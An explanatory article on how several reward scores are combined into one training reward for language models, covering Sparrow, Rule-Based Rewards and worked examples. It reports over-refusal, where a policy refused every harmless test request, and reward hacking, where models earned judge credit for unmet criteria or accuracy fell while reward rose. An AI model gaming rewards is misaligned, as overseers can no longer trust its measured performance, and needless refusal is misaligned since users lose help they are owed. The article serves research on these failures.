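# Combining many per-rule scores into one reward for training language models

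## From many scores to one reward

Reward aggregation is the step in training a language model that turns several scores for one response into a single number. Developers usually want several things from a response, such as answering the question, relying on real evidence, staying short, and avoiding threats and stereotypes. They can score each of these separately, but the training algorithm takes one number per response, so someone has to choose a formula for combining the scores. That choice affects which rules the model follows and which it gives up to satisfy others.

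### Rewards, preference scores and rule scores

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing responses. The policy writes responses to a prompt, a program or another model gives each response a number called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward responses more likely. Over thousands of prompts, the policy shifts towards whatever behaviour earns high rewards, whether or not the developers meant to reward it.

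For a sum or a piece of code, a program can check the answer and supply the reward. Most conversation has no such check, and the usual substitute is human comparison. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how this worked for InstructGPT, a model built on GPT-3. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The researchers then trained a second network, the reward model, to output a number r for each response. For every pair in which labelers preferred response a to response b, the training loss was

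−log σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A gap of 1 between two responses' scores therefore means a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring one, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. The output of such a model is a preference score. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the loss, so only the gaps carry meaning, and a preference score has no natural zero.

A rule score measures how well one response follows one rule. Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent with 23 short written rules, such as a ban on threatening statements, was an early system to use these scores. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, showed raters one rule at a time, asked them to talk the agent into breaking it, and then asked whether it had broken the rule. The researchers trained a classifier on these answers to predict the probability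 that a given dialogue violates a given rule. The rule score is one minus that probability.

Many later systems replace the special classifier with a general-purpose language model, called the judge, which is given the response and a written criterion and outputs yes or no. A list of such criteria is called a rubric, and developers often write a new one for each prompt. The score can be 1 or 0, or it can be more fine-grained. For example, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, use the logarithm of the ratio of the judge's probability for "Yes" to its probability for "No", which is positive when "Yes" is more probable.

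A human comparison reflects everything the labeler cares about, but it hides how the labeler weighed one thing against another. OpenAI's researchers prioritised helpfulness when they trained InstructGPT, then asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. With a single preference score, developers can't change the weight of each of these afterwards. With separate rule scores, they can see which rule fails, collect more data on it, and change its influence without asking anyone to compare responses again. Glaese and colleagues also found that narrow questions gave them more targeted human judgements and classifiers that needed little data.

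Some evidence suggests that written criteria help automatic judges too. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave judges of several sizes pairs of answers to health questions, one approved by practitioners and one that the researchers had altered to make it worse. Judges of every size chose the approved answer more often when they could see the rubric, and the smallest improved most. However, the judges read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, so the result is stronger evidence for writing criteria down than for scoring them one by one.

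### Why the optimiser needs one number

Many recent experiments in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, 64 in the original work and often 8 or 16 since. Each response i receives a reward Rᵢ, and the algorithm converts it into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

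The advantage measures how much better a response scored than the others in its group. If it is positive, the update makes the tokens of that response more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. A larger advantage in either direction causes a larger change, within limits that stop the policy from moving too far in one step. Older methods train an extra network to predict how much reward to expect, whereas GRPO uses the group's average. As a result, a reward matters only relative to the others in its group. When every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

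This update needs one number because it can only raise or lower a response's probability under the policy. If a response scores 0.9 for preference, 0.9 on one rule and 0.2 on another, the direction depends on how much weight we give the 0.2. Some methods combine the scores later in the calculation. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, describe a variant called MO-GRPO that computes a separate advantage for each score and then adds the advantages. They define an aggregation rule as any function f that takes the K scores of a response and returns one real number.

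Such a function loses information. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, give the simplest case, with scores of 1 or 0 for correctness, format and length. An answer that passes only on correctness has the profile (1, 0, 0), one that passes only on format has (0, 1, 0), and one that passes only on length has (0, 0, 1). With equal weights, all three earn the same reward, so GRPO treats the correct answer the same as the two wrong ones.

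Reinforcement learning researchers have long disputed whether a single number can be enough. The reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this assumes any two outcomes are comparable and no two goods are incommensurable. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues against the single number more directly, in reply to researchers who held that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) treats a weighted sum as the only way for one reward to represent correctness, format, fluency, safety and user preference together. That seems too narrow, because a minimum or a veto also yields one number, and each differs in whether a high score on one objective can make up for a low score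 on another.

### Five ways of combining scores

In the formulas below, p is the preference score, s₁ to sₙ are the rule scores, and R is the combined reward. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. In practice, scores often use different scales, and developers have to convert them to a common scale first.

**Weighted sum.** Multiply each score by a fixed weight and add:

R = w₀p + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ.

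Summing or averaging was still the default in late 2026, according to Fan and colleagues. Gunjal and colleagues' version for rubrics has no preference score and divides the weighted sum by the total weight, so that prompts with 7 and 20 criteria produce comparable rewards. They set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for criteria labelled essential, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones.

In a weighted sum, a gain on one rule can offset a loss on another, at a rate set by their weights. If two rules have equal weight, a gain of 0.3 on one cancels a loss of 0.3 on the other. A policy can exploit this compensation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) documents a medical model that collects points for easy advice and misses the one decision that matters.

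**Minimum.** Take the lowest score and ignore the rest:

R = min(p, s₁, …, sₙ).

When the reward is the lowest of the scores, high scores on other rules can't make up for a bad one. Improving a score that is already above the lowest also doesn't raise the reward.

**Veto gate.** Cancel the reward if any named rule score falls below a threshold t:

R = p if every sᵢ ≥ t, and R = 0 otherwise.

Yes-or-no verdicts gate the reward by multiplication. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary reward by the verdicts on a set of rules against reward exploitation, so a single 0 makes the whole reward 0. The base reward need not be a preference score, and the condition can be more complex. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) starts from a weighted sum and sets it to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met.

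**Penalty.** Subtract an amount for each rule that falls short of a target t:

R = p − λ[max(0, t − s₁) + … + max(0, t − sₙ)].

The multiplier λ sets how strongly a violation lowers the reward. Developers can fix λ in advance or let the training procedure adjust it. A rule score at or above the target gets no penalty, and a small miss gets a smaller penalty than a large one, which is the main difference from a veto.

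Many penalties in practice have no target, so the reward is just a weighted sum with some negative weights. For example, the reward in *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical reinforcement learning, adds points for correctness and grounding in evidence, and subtracts points for cost, redundancy and number of actions. The model received the grounding points whether or not its answer was correct.

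**Lexicographic order.** Compare two responses on the most important score, and look at the next score only to break a tie. Response y beats response y′ if

s₁(y) > s₁(y′), or s₁(y) = s₁(y′) and s₂(y) > s₂(y′), and so on down the list.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) gives the usual reason for this kind of order, which is that responses should not become more concise by becoming less correct. An order produces a ranking, but GRPO requires numbers, so developers have to convert the ranking, for instance by using each response's rank in its group. Finely graded scores also almost never tie exactly, so the most important score alone determines the ranking unless developers round the scores or treat everything above some level as equal.

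Fan and colleagues separate the choice of weights from the choice of formula, and note that any method of choosing weights can be paired with any method of aggregation. Other approaches fall outside the five. Gunjal and colleagues tried giving a judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, so the judge combines the rules implicitly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes keeping several policies that make different trade-offs and choosing among them afterwards.

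### Four responses compared

Suppose the policy has written four responses to one prompt, with these scores:

| Response | Preference | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| X | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Z | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

People like W, but it badly breaks rule B. X is mediocre on all three scores. Y follows both rules almost perfectly, but people dislike it. Z is popular but somewhat weak on rule A. No response is at least as good as another on all three scores, so within this group all four lie on the Pareto front, the set of options where no score can be raised without lowering another.

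An equal mean puts Y first:

- W: (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2)/3 = 0.667
- X: (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.600
- Y: (0.3 + 0.95 + 0.95)/3 = 0.733
- Z: (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.65)/3 = 0.650

Y has the lowest preference score of the four, but two rules together outweigh one preference. Weights of 0.6 for preference and 0.2 for each rule reverse this, and W comes first despite its 0.2 on rule B:

- W: 0.54 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.76
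- X: 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.60
- Y: 0.18 + 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.56
- Z: 0.48 + 0.10 + 0.13 = 0.71

The lowest scores of W, X, Y and Z are 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, so X wins under the minimum. A veto on any rule score below 0.4 removes W, and Z wins among the remaining three with the highest preference score, 0.8. When rule A takes priority over rule B, and rule B over preference, Y wins on rule A alone, with 0.95 to W's 0.9. Y would still win if that gap were 0.001.

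For the penalty, set the target at 0.6. W misses it by 0.4 on rule B, Z misses it by 0.1 on rule A, and X and Y never miss it. The rewards are then

W: 0.9 − 0.4λ, X: 0.6, Y: 0.3, Z: 0.8 − 0.1λ.

W beats Z when 0.9 − 0.4λ > 0.8 − 0.1λ, that is, when λ is below 1/3. Between 1/3 and 2, Z leads. The penalty for Z's small shortfall also grows with λ, so above 2 its reward drops below 0.6 and X leads. W and Z tie at exactly 1/3, and Z and X tie at exactly 2.

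| Aggregation rule | W | X | Y | Z | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mean | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.733 | 0.650 | Y |
| Weights 0.6/0.2/0.2 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.71 | W |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | X |
| Veto below 0.4, then preference | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | Z |
| Penalty, λ = 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.78 | W |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Z |
| Penalty, λ = 3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | X |
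| Order A, B, preference | 2nd | 3rd | 1st | 4th | Y |

So each of the four can come first, with no change to any score.

### Training and reranking

Developers can use a combined score for reranking or for training. In reranking, the policy writes several responses, the formula scores them, and the user sees only the best. Sparrow could do this with eight candidates per reply. Reranking leaves the policy unchanged, while training uses the combined score as a reward to update it. Glaese and colleagues note that reranking takes a lot of computation every time someone uses the model, while reinforcement learning takes a lot once, during training, and adds none to each reply. Developers can also use both methods together.

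The formula matters more in training. For reranking only first place counts, but GRPO uses all the gaps. Take the four responses again. Under the equal mean the group average is 0.6625 and the standard deviation about 0.048, which gives these advantages:

W +0.09, X −1.31, Y +1.49, Z −0.26.

Under the minimum, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.158:

W −1.26, X +1.26, Y −0.63, Z +0.63.

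Every sign has flipped. Each response that one formula makes more likely, the other makes less likely.

Training can also make responses that exploit a loophole in the formula more common, whereas reranking can only select from what the existing policy writes. If one response in a thousand exploits the loophole, a group of eight will contain such a response less than 1% of the time. When one appears in training, it receives a large advantage, so later groups contain more responses like it, and exploiting the loophole can become the policy's normal behaviour.

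### Three causes of a bad result

Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for falls. Li and colleagues use a formal definition from earlier work, under which a measured reward is hackable if one policy can score higher than another on it but lower on the true reward. In a system with many scores, the fault may lie in a rule score, the list of rules, or the formula that combines the scores, and each has a different remedy.

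A model can learn to earn credit for criteria it hasn't met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had three stronger models grade the same responses on the same criteria. Among criteria that had newly earned credit, the weighted share that all three stronger judges rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. In the most common failure, a criterion had two requirements and the training judge gave credit when the response met only one. With a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. The obvious remedy here is a better judge, since the scores that the formula combines are wrong.

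Mahmoud and colleagues also had the panel of strong models compare answers from the medical model trained under the better judge with answers from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 2.91 in conciseness, 1.10 in relevance and 0.85 in factual correctness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, and very little went to criteria against padding or error. The researchers acknowledge that the reference judges are themselves language models, that each configuration was trained only once, and that the link between the rubrics' makeup and the decline is a correlation.

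The formula that combines scores can reward the wrong behavior even when the scores are sound and the important rule is included. Yuan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for correctness, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Wrong answers received no credit for correctness, but a short, well-formatted wrong answer still earned two points out of three and was much easier to produce than a correct one.

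Whether the formula is at fault depends on which response the reward should have favoured. In the four-response example, an equal mean pushes the policy towards Y, the response people like least. A developer who cares mainly about rules A and B intends this result, but it is a failure for one who wanted a helpful assistant with a few limits.

In principle, researchers can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. They can find scores where the judge was fooled by having a stronger judge mark the same responses against the same rules, and they can find missing rules by asking strong judges for an overall verdict without the rules. To test the formula, they have to retrain with a different one while keeping the rules and the judge the same. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this for medical advice, where Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed a similar reversal to incomplete rubrics.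 Grouping the criteria so that those in a group had to be met together, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the lost quality. The formula therefore caused part of the damage, but it's unclear how much of the rest a different formula could have prevented.

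## Sparrow: averaging 23 rule scores and adding a preference score

Sparrow is a research model that answers factual questions and can search the web for evidence. DeepMind built it on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and presented it in September 2022. Its developers had 23 rule scores and a preference score for each reply, and they combined these scores in two ways. They used one formula to compute the reward in training and another to pick the best of eight candidate replies.

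### The rules and the models that score them

Eighteen of the rules cover harm and misinformation. Two ban stereotypes and microaggressions, five ban hate and harassment (threats and insults, for example), and four forbid the agent from posing as a human with a body, feelings or relationships. Seven concern misinformation and include bans on medical, legal and financial advice. The remaining five are a general ban on harmful statements and four helpfulness rules, which require the agent to make sense, stay on topic, address the user's question and avoid needless repetition. Glaese and colleagues drew the harm rules from research on harmful language and the helpfulness rules from mistakes they saw in an early version of the agent.

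One classifier scores all 23 rules. It takes the conversation, followed by a question about whether Sparrow followed a particular rule, and gives a probability for "Yes" and for "No". Scoring another rule only requires changing the rule's text in the question. The classifier processes the conversation once and reuses the result for every rule, so extra rules add little computation. Most of its training data came from 14,576 conversations in which raters tried to make an agent break a rule.

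A separate preference model learned from about 73,000 comparisons in which raters picked the best of two to five replies. Its scores work like those of InstructGPT's reward model.

The researchers also needed to predict whether a conversation had broken any rule, so they took the highest violation probability among the rules, which is equivalent to taking the lowest rule score. This method gave a violating conversation a higher risk score than a clean one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a classifier they trained on a single safe-or-unsafe label. For the training reward, however, they averaged the rule scores.

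### The training reward

The reward for each of Sparrow's replies was

R = p̃ + (s̃₁ + s̃₂ + … + s̃₂₃)/23 − βT − γI.

Here p̃ is the preference score and s̃₁ to s̃₂₃ are the rule scores. The tilde marks a score normalised by subtracting its running average and dividing by its running standard deviation, which makes scores with different ranges comparable. T is the number of tokens in the reply, and β is a small constant that encourages brevity. I is 1 if the reply is badly formatted and 0 otherwise, and γ is a large constant.

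The 23 rules together have the same nominal weight as the preference score, and each rule has a twenty-third of that. A threat therefore counts no more than a needless repetition. Glaese and colleagues didn't fit these weights to data, though OpenAI later did so for its own rule scores. The formatting term is the only one that resembles a veto, since γ is so large that a high preference score can't realistically offset it.

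### The reranking formula

When it answers a user, Sparrow writes four replies without searching. It also writes two search queries, takes two results from each, and writes one reply for each result. The formula for choosing among these eight candidates is

Q = σ(p − p̄) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₂₃)^(1/23),

where p̄ is the average preference score on a validation set and σ is the same function as in InstructGPT's loss. An average reply gets 0.5 for the first factor, and a reply 1 point above average gets 0.73. This factor never reaches 1, however much people like the reply.

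The second factor is the geometric mean of the rule scores, which is the 23rd root of their product. Each rule score is the probability that the reply follows that rule, used without normalisation. Because the formula multiplies the two factors, a reply needs both a good preference score and good rule scores to rank first.

### What one broken rule costs

Suppose the classifier is 99% sure that a reply breaks one rule and certain that it follows the other 22. The rule scores are then 0.01 once and 1 twenty-two times:

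- arithmetic mean: (22 + 0.01)/23 = 0.957
- geometric mean: 0.01^(1/23) = 0.819

The arithmetic mean falls by about 4% and the geometric mean by about 18%, so neither works as a veto. Both also depend on how many rules are on the list:

| Number of rules | Fall in arithmetic mean | Fall in geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.8% | 60.2% |
| 23 | 4.3% | 18.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

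Adding a rule that the reply follows reduces the penalty for a given violation. Fan and colleagues derive the general form of this dilution. In an equally weighted average, a criterion's influence is the gap between its typical scores for responses that satisfy it and responses that don't, divided by the number of criteria.

A geometric mean drops to zero if any score is exactly zero, but a classifier's probabilities almost never are. With 23 rules, one score would have to fall from 1 to about 1 in 8 million to halve the mean.

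The two means can also rank replies differently. If a second reply scores 0.9 on all 23 rules, meaning it probably follows each one, both of its means are 0.9. The reply that almost certainly breaks a rule ranks higher by the arithmetic mean, at 0.957, but lower by the geometric mean, at 0.819. If the second reply scores 0.8 on every rule instead, it ranks lower by both means.

In reranking, then, a popular reply can win despite a clear violation. If the clean candidate has an average preference score, its total is 0.5. The rule-breaking candidate beats it when its preference factor exceeds 0.5/0.819 = 0.61, meaning raters would choose it over the clean one about 61% of the time. The preference factor can't exceed 1, so once the clean candidate's preference score is about 1.5 above average, its total passes 0.819 and the rule-breaking candidate can't win. The training reward has no such limit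 because it adds the preference score without squashing it.

### How normalisation changes the cost

The effect of the 4% fall on training depends on its size after normalisation. Glaese and colleagues describe this step in two ways. Their main text reads as if they averaged the 23 rule scores and then normalised the average, but the formula in their appendix normalises each rule score before averaging. The size of the fall can differ greatly between the two methods.

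Suppose 10% of replies break exactly one rule, every rule is broken equally often, and the scores are 0.01 for a broken rule and 1 otherwise.

The average is 1 for a clean reply and 0.957 for a reply that breaks one rule, a gap of 0.043. The standard deviation of the average is 0.3 × 0.043 = 0.013. After normalisation, the gap is therefore 0.043/0.013, or 3.3 standard deviations. Dividing by 23 shrinks the gap and the standard deviation equally, so the number of rules does not affect the normalised gap.

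Sparrow normalises each rule's score. Only 0.43% of replies break any given rule, so that rule's score has a standard deviation of about 0.065. A violation lowers the score by 0.99, or 15.2 standard deviations. The formula then divides this by 23, the number of rules, which leaves a penalty of 0.66.

The normalised preference score has a standard deviation of 1, so these penalties can be compared directly with it. If preference scores are normally distributed and don't depend on whether a reply breaks a rule, a violating reply gets a higher reward than a clean one about 1% of the time when the penalty is 3.3, and about 32% of the time when it is 0.66.

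Real classifier scores are noisier than this. If the classifier is less sure about unusual conversations, all the rule scores may rise and fall together. With a shared variation of 0.1 in the other 22 scores, the penalty for a violation under the main text's version drops from 3.3 to about 0.45 standard deviations. The running standard deviation also changes as the policy learns. When violations become rare, the penalty for each one is more standard deviations, but normalisation also magnifies small errors in the classifier's scores.

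So the 4% figure understates how much a violation could lower the reward in training. The size of the drop depends on how much the scores varied, which Glaese and colleagues don't report.

### The geometric mean as a training reward

Sparrow used the geometric mean only for reranking, though later researchers have trained with it. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) points out that a plain weighted average lets high scores offset low ones and also rewards raising a satisfactory score as much as raising an unacceptable one. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a system for ranking lists of items, uses a weighted geometric mean because it responds more strongly to a low score. The system replaces very low scores with a small positive minimum so that one of them can't reduce the reward to zero. The paper cautions that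 the geometric mean doesn't guarantee improvement on every objective.

*C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the arithmetic and geometric means in drug design. It used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to edit molecules, improving the properties that fell short and preserving the ones that were already good. The model succeeded on 33.7% of molecules before this training, 24.2% after training with the arithmetic mean, and 39.7% after training with the geometric mean. Training with the arithmetic mean also made the molecules less like the originals, with average similarity falling from 0.58 to 0.35, while the geometric mean kept it at 0.58.

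This is good evidence that an arithmetic mean can make a model worse at meeting several requirements at once, but it may not apply to Sparrow. These tasks had three or four properties each, and lowering one score from 1 to 0.01 cuts a geometric mean of four scores by 68%, but a geometric mean of 23 by only 18%. The two runs also left out Gao and colleagues' step for putting the properties on a common scale. Multiplying one property's scores by ten lets it dominate an arithmetic mean, but it multiplies every geometric mean by the same factor, which GRPO then cancels. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the geometric mean being less sensitive to differences in scale.

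### What DeepMind measured

Glaese and colleagues measured Sparrow's rule-breaking with the same adversarial conversations that had supplied the classifier's training data, each aimed at one of the 18 harm and misinformation rules. They measured helpfulness by asking raters to pick the best of three replies. One came from Sparrow, and the others came from two versions of Chinchilla that had a prompt but no further training, one that always searched and one that never did.

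With both reinforcement learning and reranking, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of the adversarial conversations. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) reports that the original dialogue model did so roughly three times as often. Sparrow also did best of the tested agents on preference. These results reflect the whole system, including the search results, the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and the choice among eight candidates.

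A smaller experiment comes closer to showing what the rule scores contributed. The researchers trained versions of Chinchilla without search or reranking, varying whether the reward included the rule scores and whether the training conversations included questions meant to provoke violations. When the agent was trained on the preference score alone, raters liked it much more, but it broke rules more often. Adding either the rule scores or the provocative questions reduced violations. The version with both had the lowest violation rate, and raters still preferred it to the prompted Chinchilla by a wide margin.

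The experiment supports using rule scores, but the researchers never retrained with a formula other than the average, such as the minimum they had already used to detect violations. It is therefore unclear whether a different formula would have done better than 8%.

### The rules that did not improve

An overall rate can hide large differences between rules. Sparrow resisted attack better than the baselines on most of the 18 rules, but not on those about stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest three reasons.

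One is a shortage of data. They collected fewer ratings for some rules to protect raters from distressing material, and they place all five in this group. Their own counts fit this explanation only loosely:

| Rule | Ratings collected | Rated as broken | Among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,168 | 19% | Yes |
| Legal advice | 1,022 | 8% | Yes |
| Insults | 562 | 14% | Yes |
| Stereotypes | 546 | 14% | Yes |
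| Microaggressions | 515 | 10% | Yes |
| Conspiracy theories | 734 | 13% | No |
| Threats | 517 | 9% | No |
| Sexual aggression | 284 | 13% | No |

The ban on sexual aggression had the fewest ratings of the 23 rules and isn't among the five, while the ban on medical advice had more ratings than most. The quality of the ratings probably matters too. For instance, raters often disagreed about whether a reply contained a microaggression, and a classifier can't learn a clear boundary from inconsistent labels.

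Search results are another likely cause. Sparrow often found convincing pages to support answers on medical and financial topics, and sometimes found pages with stereotyped opinions. When a user asked how to sue someone who had slapped them, Sparrow replied that they could sue for battery and quoted a legal website. The rater marked the reply as a definite violation.

The researchers also point out that many of the people who compared replies had never worked on the rules. They may have unknowingly picked replies that broke the rules, and the preference model would then have learned to reward such replies.

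This last explanation suggests that averaging might do the most harm when raters like a reply that breaks a rule. Even a weak penalty can discourage threats, because few people would prefer a threatening reply. But specific, well-sourced legal advice may please a rater who doesn't know that a rule forbids it. The preference score then rewards the advice, and the rule against it has only a twenty-third of the weight. Overlap between rules may add to the imbalance. A hateful reply could break the rules on insults, identity attacks, harassment and general harm at once, which would lower the arithmetic mean by 17%, while legal advice may break only one rule and lower it by 4%. No experiment on Sparrow tested either idea, and neither explains why insults failed to improve.

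Changing the formula wouldn't fully fix Sparrow's stereotyping, because each rule score judges one conversation and can't detect a bias that appears only across many. Glaese and colleagues asked the agent questions about people from different social groups, including some questions that didn't contain enough information to answer. After reinforcement learning, Sparrow said "I don't know" less often, and its accuracy on these unanswerable questions fell from 87% to 65%. Its wrong answers tended to follow stereotypes.

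DeepMind expected the list of rules to grow. Glaese and colleagues discuss hundreds or thousands of rules, and note that developers can reweight the rules after collecting the data. In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's developers, said that a longer list would probably have to become "somewhat hierarchical", with general rules at the top and details about particular cases below. He was describing how to organize the rules, but grouping their scores the same way could also reduce how much averaging dilutes a single violation. If 1,000 detailed rules were grouped under ten headings, and each heading's score was the lowest in its group, one clear violation would lower the overall average by about 10% instead of 0.1%.

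## OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards: fitting the weights of the sum

Rule-Based Rewards is an OpenAI method for safety training in which an algorithm chooses how much each rule score counts. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) first wrote down how responses to a prompt should rank. They then fitted the weights so that the total reward, which includes the preference score, produced that ranking. Sparrow's developers had instead given every rule equal weight.

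OpenAI wanted to rely less on human safety data, which is slow to collect and goes out of date when the policy changes. The data can also have flaws that only show up after training. In one experiment, the reward model's training data contained too few examples of needless refusals marked as bad. The resulting policy refused every harmless request in the test set, even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's comparisons.

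### From a policy document to features

The method starts with a written policy that assigns a response type to each kind of request. Requests for things such as criminal advice get a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Users who express a wish to harm themselves get a soft refusal, which acknowledges their feelings before declining. The model should comply with all other requests, including borderline ones such as classifying a hateful text.

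Mu and colleagues broke this policy into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response. One states that the response contains a short apology, another that it criticises the user's request, and another that it contains disallowed content. A grader, a language model fine-tuned for helpfulness without safety data, judges one proposition at a time. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature, a number from 0 to 1 that enters the reward.

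The researchers also grouped the propositions into classes. Their simplified example has three: ideal, less good and unacceptable. The experiments used five: ideal, acceptable with flaws in style, unacceptable, illogical, and containing disallowed content. To get the probability of each class, the researchers multiplied the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then rescaled the results so that the five class probabilities sum to 1. They used these probabilities as features too.

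Because the probabilities are multiplied, one low probability keeps the product low even when the others are high. For example, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a product of about 0.08. But the final reward is still a sum, so a high preference score can offset a low class probability.

### The ranking loss

The total reward is

R = p + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N,

where p is the preference score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, φ₁ to φ_N are the features, and w₁ to w_N are the weights to be fitted. There are 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance.

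Fitting the weights requires responses whose correct ranking is known. For each of about 6,700 prompts, the researchers had a model write four responses with specified traits. A prompt that calls for a hard refusal might get one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and one answer containing the disallowed content. Automatic filters checked that each response had the intended traits. The policy document then determines the ranking, so nobody has to compare the responses by hand.

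For every pair in which response a should rank above response b, the loss is

max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a)).

This is a hinge loss, which is zero when a leads by at least 1 and otherwise equals the shortfall. An optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs, while the reward model and the grader stay fixed. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type are enough for a low error rate.

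Very large weights could also satisfy the loss, but the rule scores would then outweigh the preference score in the total. Mu and colleagues therefore used weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, at the strongest setting that didn't raise the error rate on held-out examples. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* explains that the rules should affect the total no more than necessary, so that the preference score can still guide qualities such as writing style.

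### A small fit with invented numbers

An example has one prompt that calls for a hard refusal, three responses, and two features for each response: the probability that it is ideal and the probability that it contains disallowed content.

| Response | Preference p | Ideal φ₁ | Disallowed φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Judgmental refusal | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Disallowed answer | 2.4 | 0 | 1 |

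The policy ranks them in the order shown, and the preference score ranks them the other way round. The three pairs have these losses, each with a floor of zero:

- polite over judgmental: 1.6 − 0.8w₁
- judgmental over disallowed: 2.2 − 0.1w₁ + w₂
- polite over disallowed: 2.8 − 0.9w₁ + w₂

Raising w₁ lowers all three losses, and lowering w₂ reduces the last two.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Polite refusal | Judgmental refusal | Disallowed answer | Summed loss |
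|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| 1, −1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 2, −2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

With weights of 1 and −1, the polite refusal ranks first, but the disallowed answer still scores higher than the judgmental refusal. Weights of 2 and −2 are the smallest that bring the loss to zero.

The fitted weights depend on the reward model. If it had scored the disallowed answer at −1 instead of 2.4, w₂ could have stayed at zero. Fitting can therefore correct for a particular reward model's bias. When Mu and colleagues added rule-based rewards to a reward model that scored refusals too highly, needless refusals fell by 16 percentage points. With another reward model, trained on outdated safety data, they fell by 10 points.

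### Hand labels and the size of the grader

The method still needs some human labels. The researchers marked by hand which propositions were true of 518 responses: 268 for compliance, 132 for hard refusals and 118 for soft refusals. They used these labels to improve the grader's prompts and used the synthetic rankings to fit the weights. On a combined measure of safety and willingness to answer, a policy trained on human safety data cut down to 518 responses scored 81.5, while one trained with rule-based rewards scored 94.1. Different people labelled the two sets, so this is only a rough comparison.

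The grader's size strongly affects both its accuracy on the hand-labelled set and how often the fitted reward ranked a faulty response above the ideal one, as the next table shows.

| Grader | Training compute | Accuracy on propositions | Errors, hard refusal | Errors, soft refusal | Errors, comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
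| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

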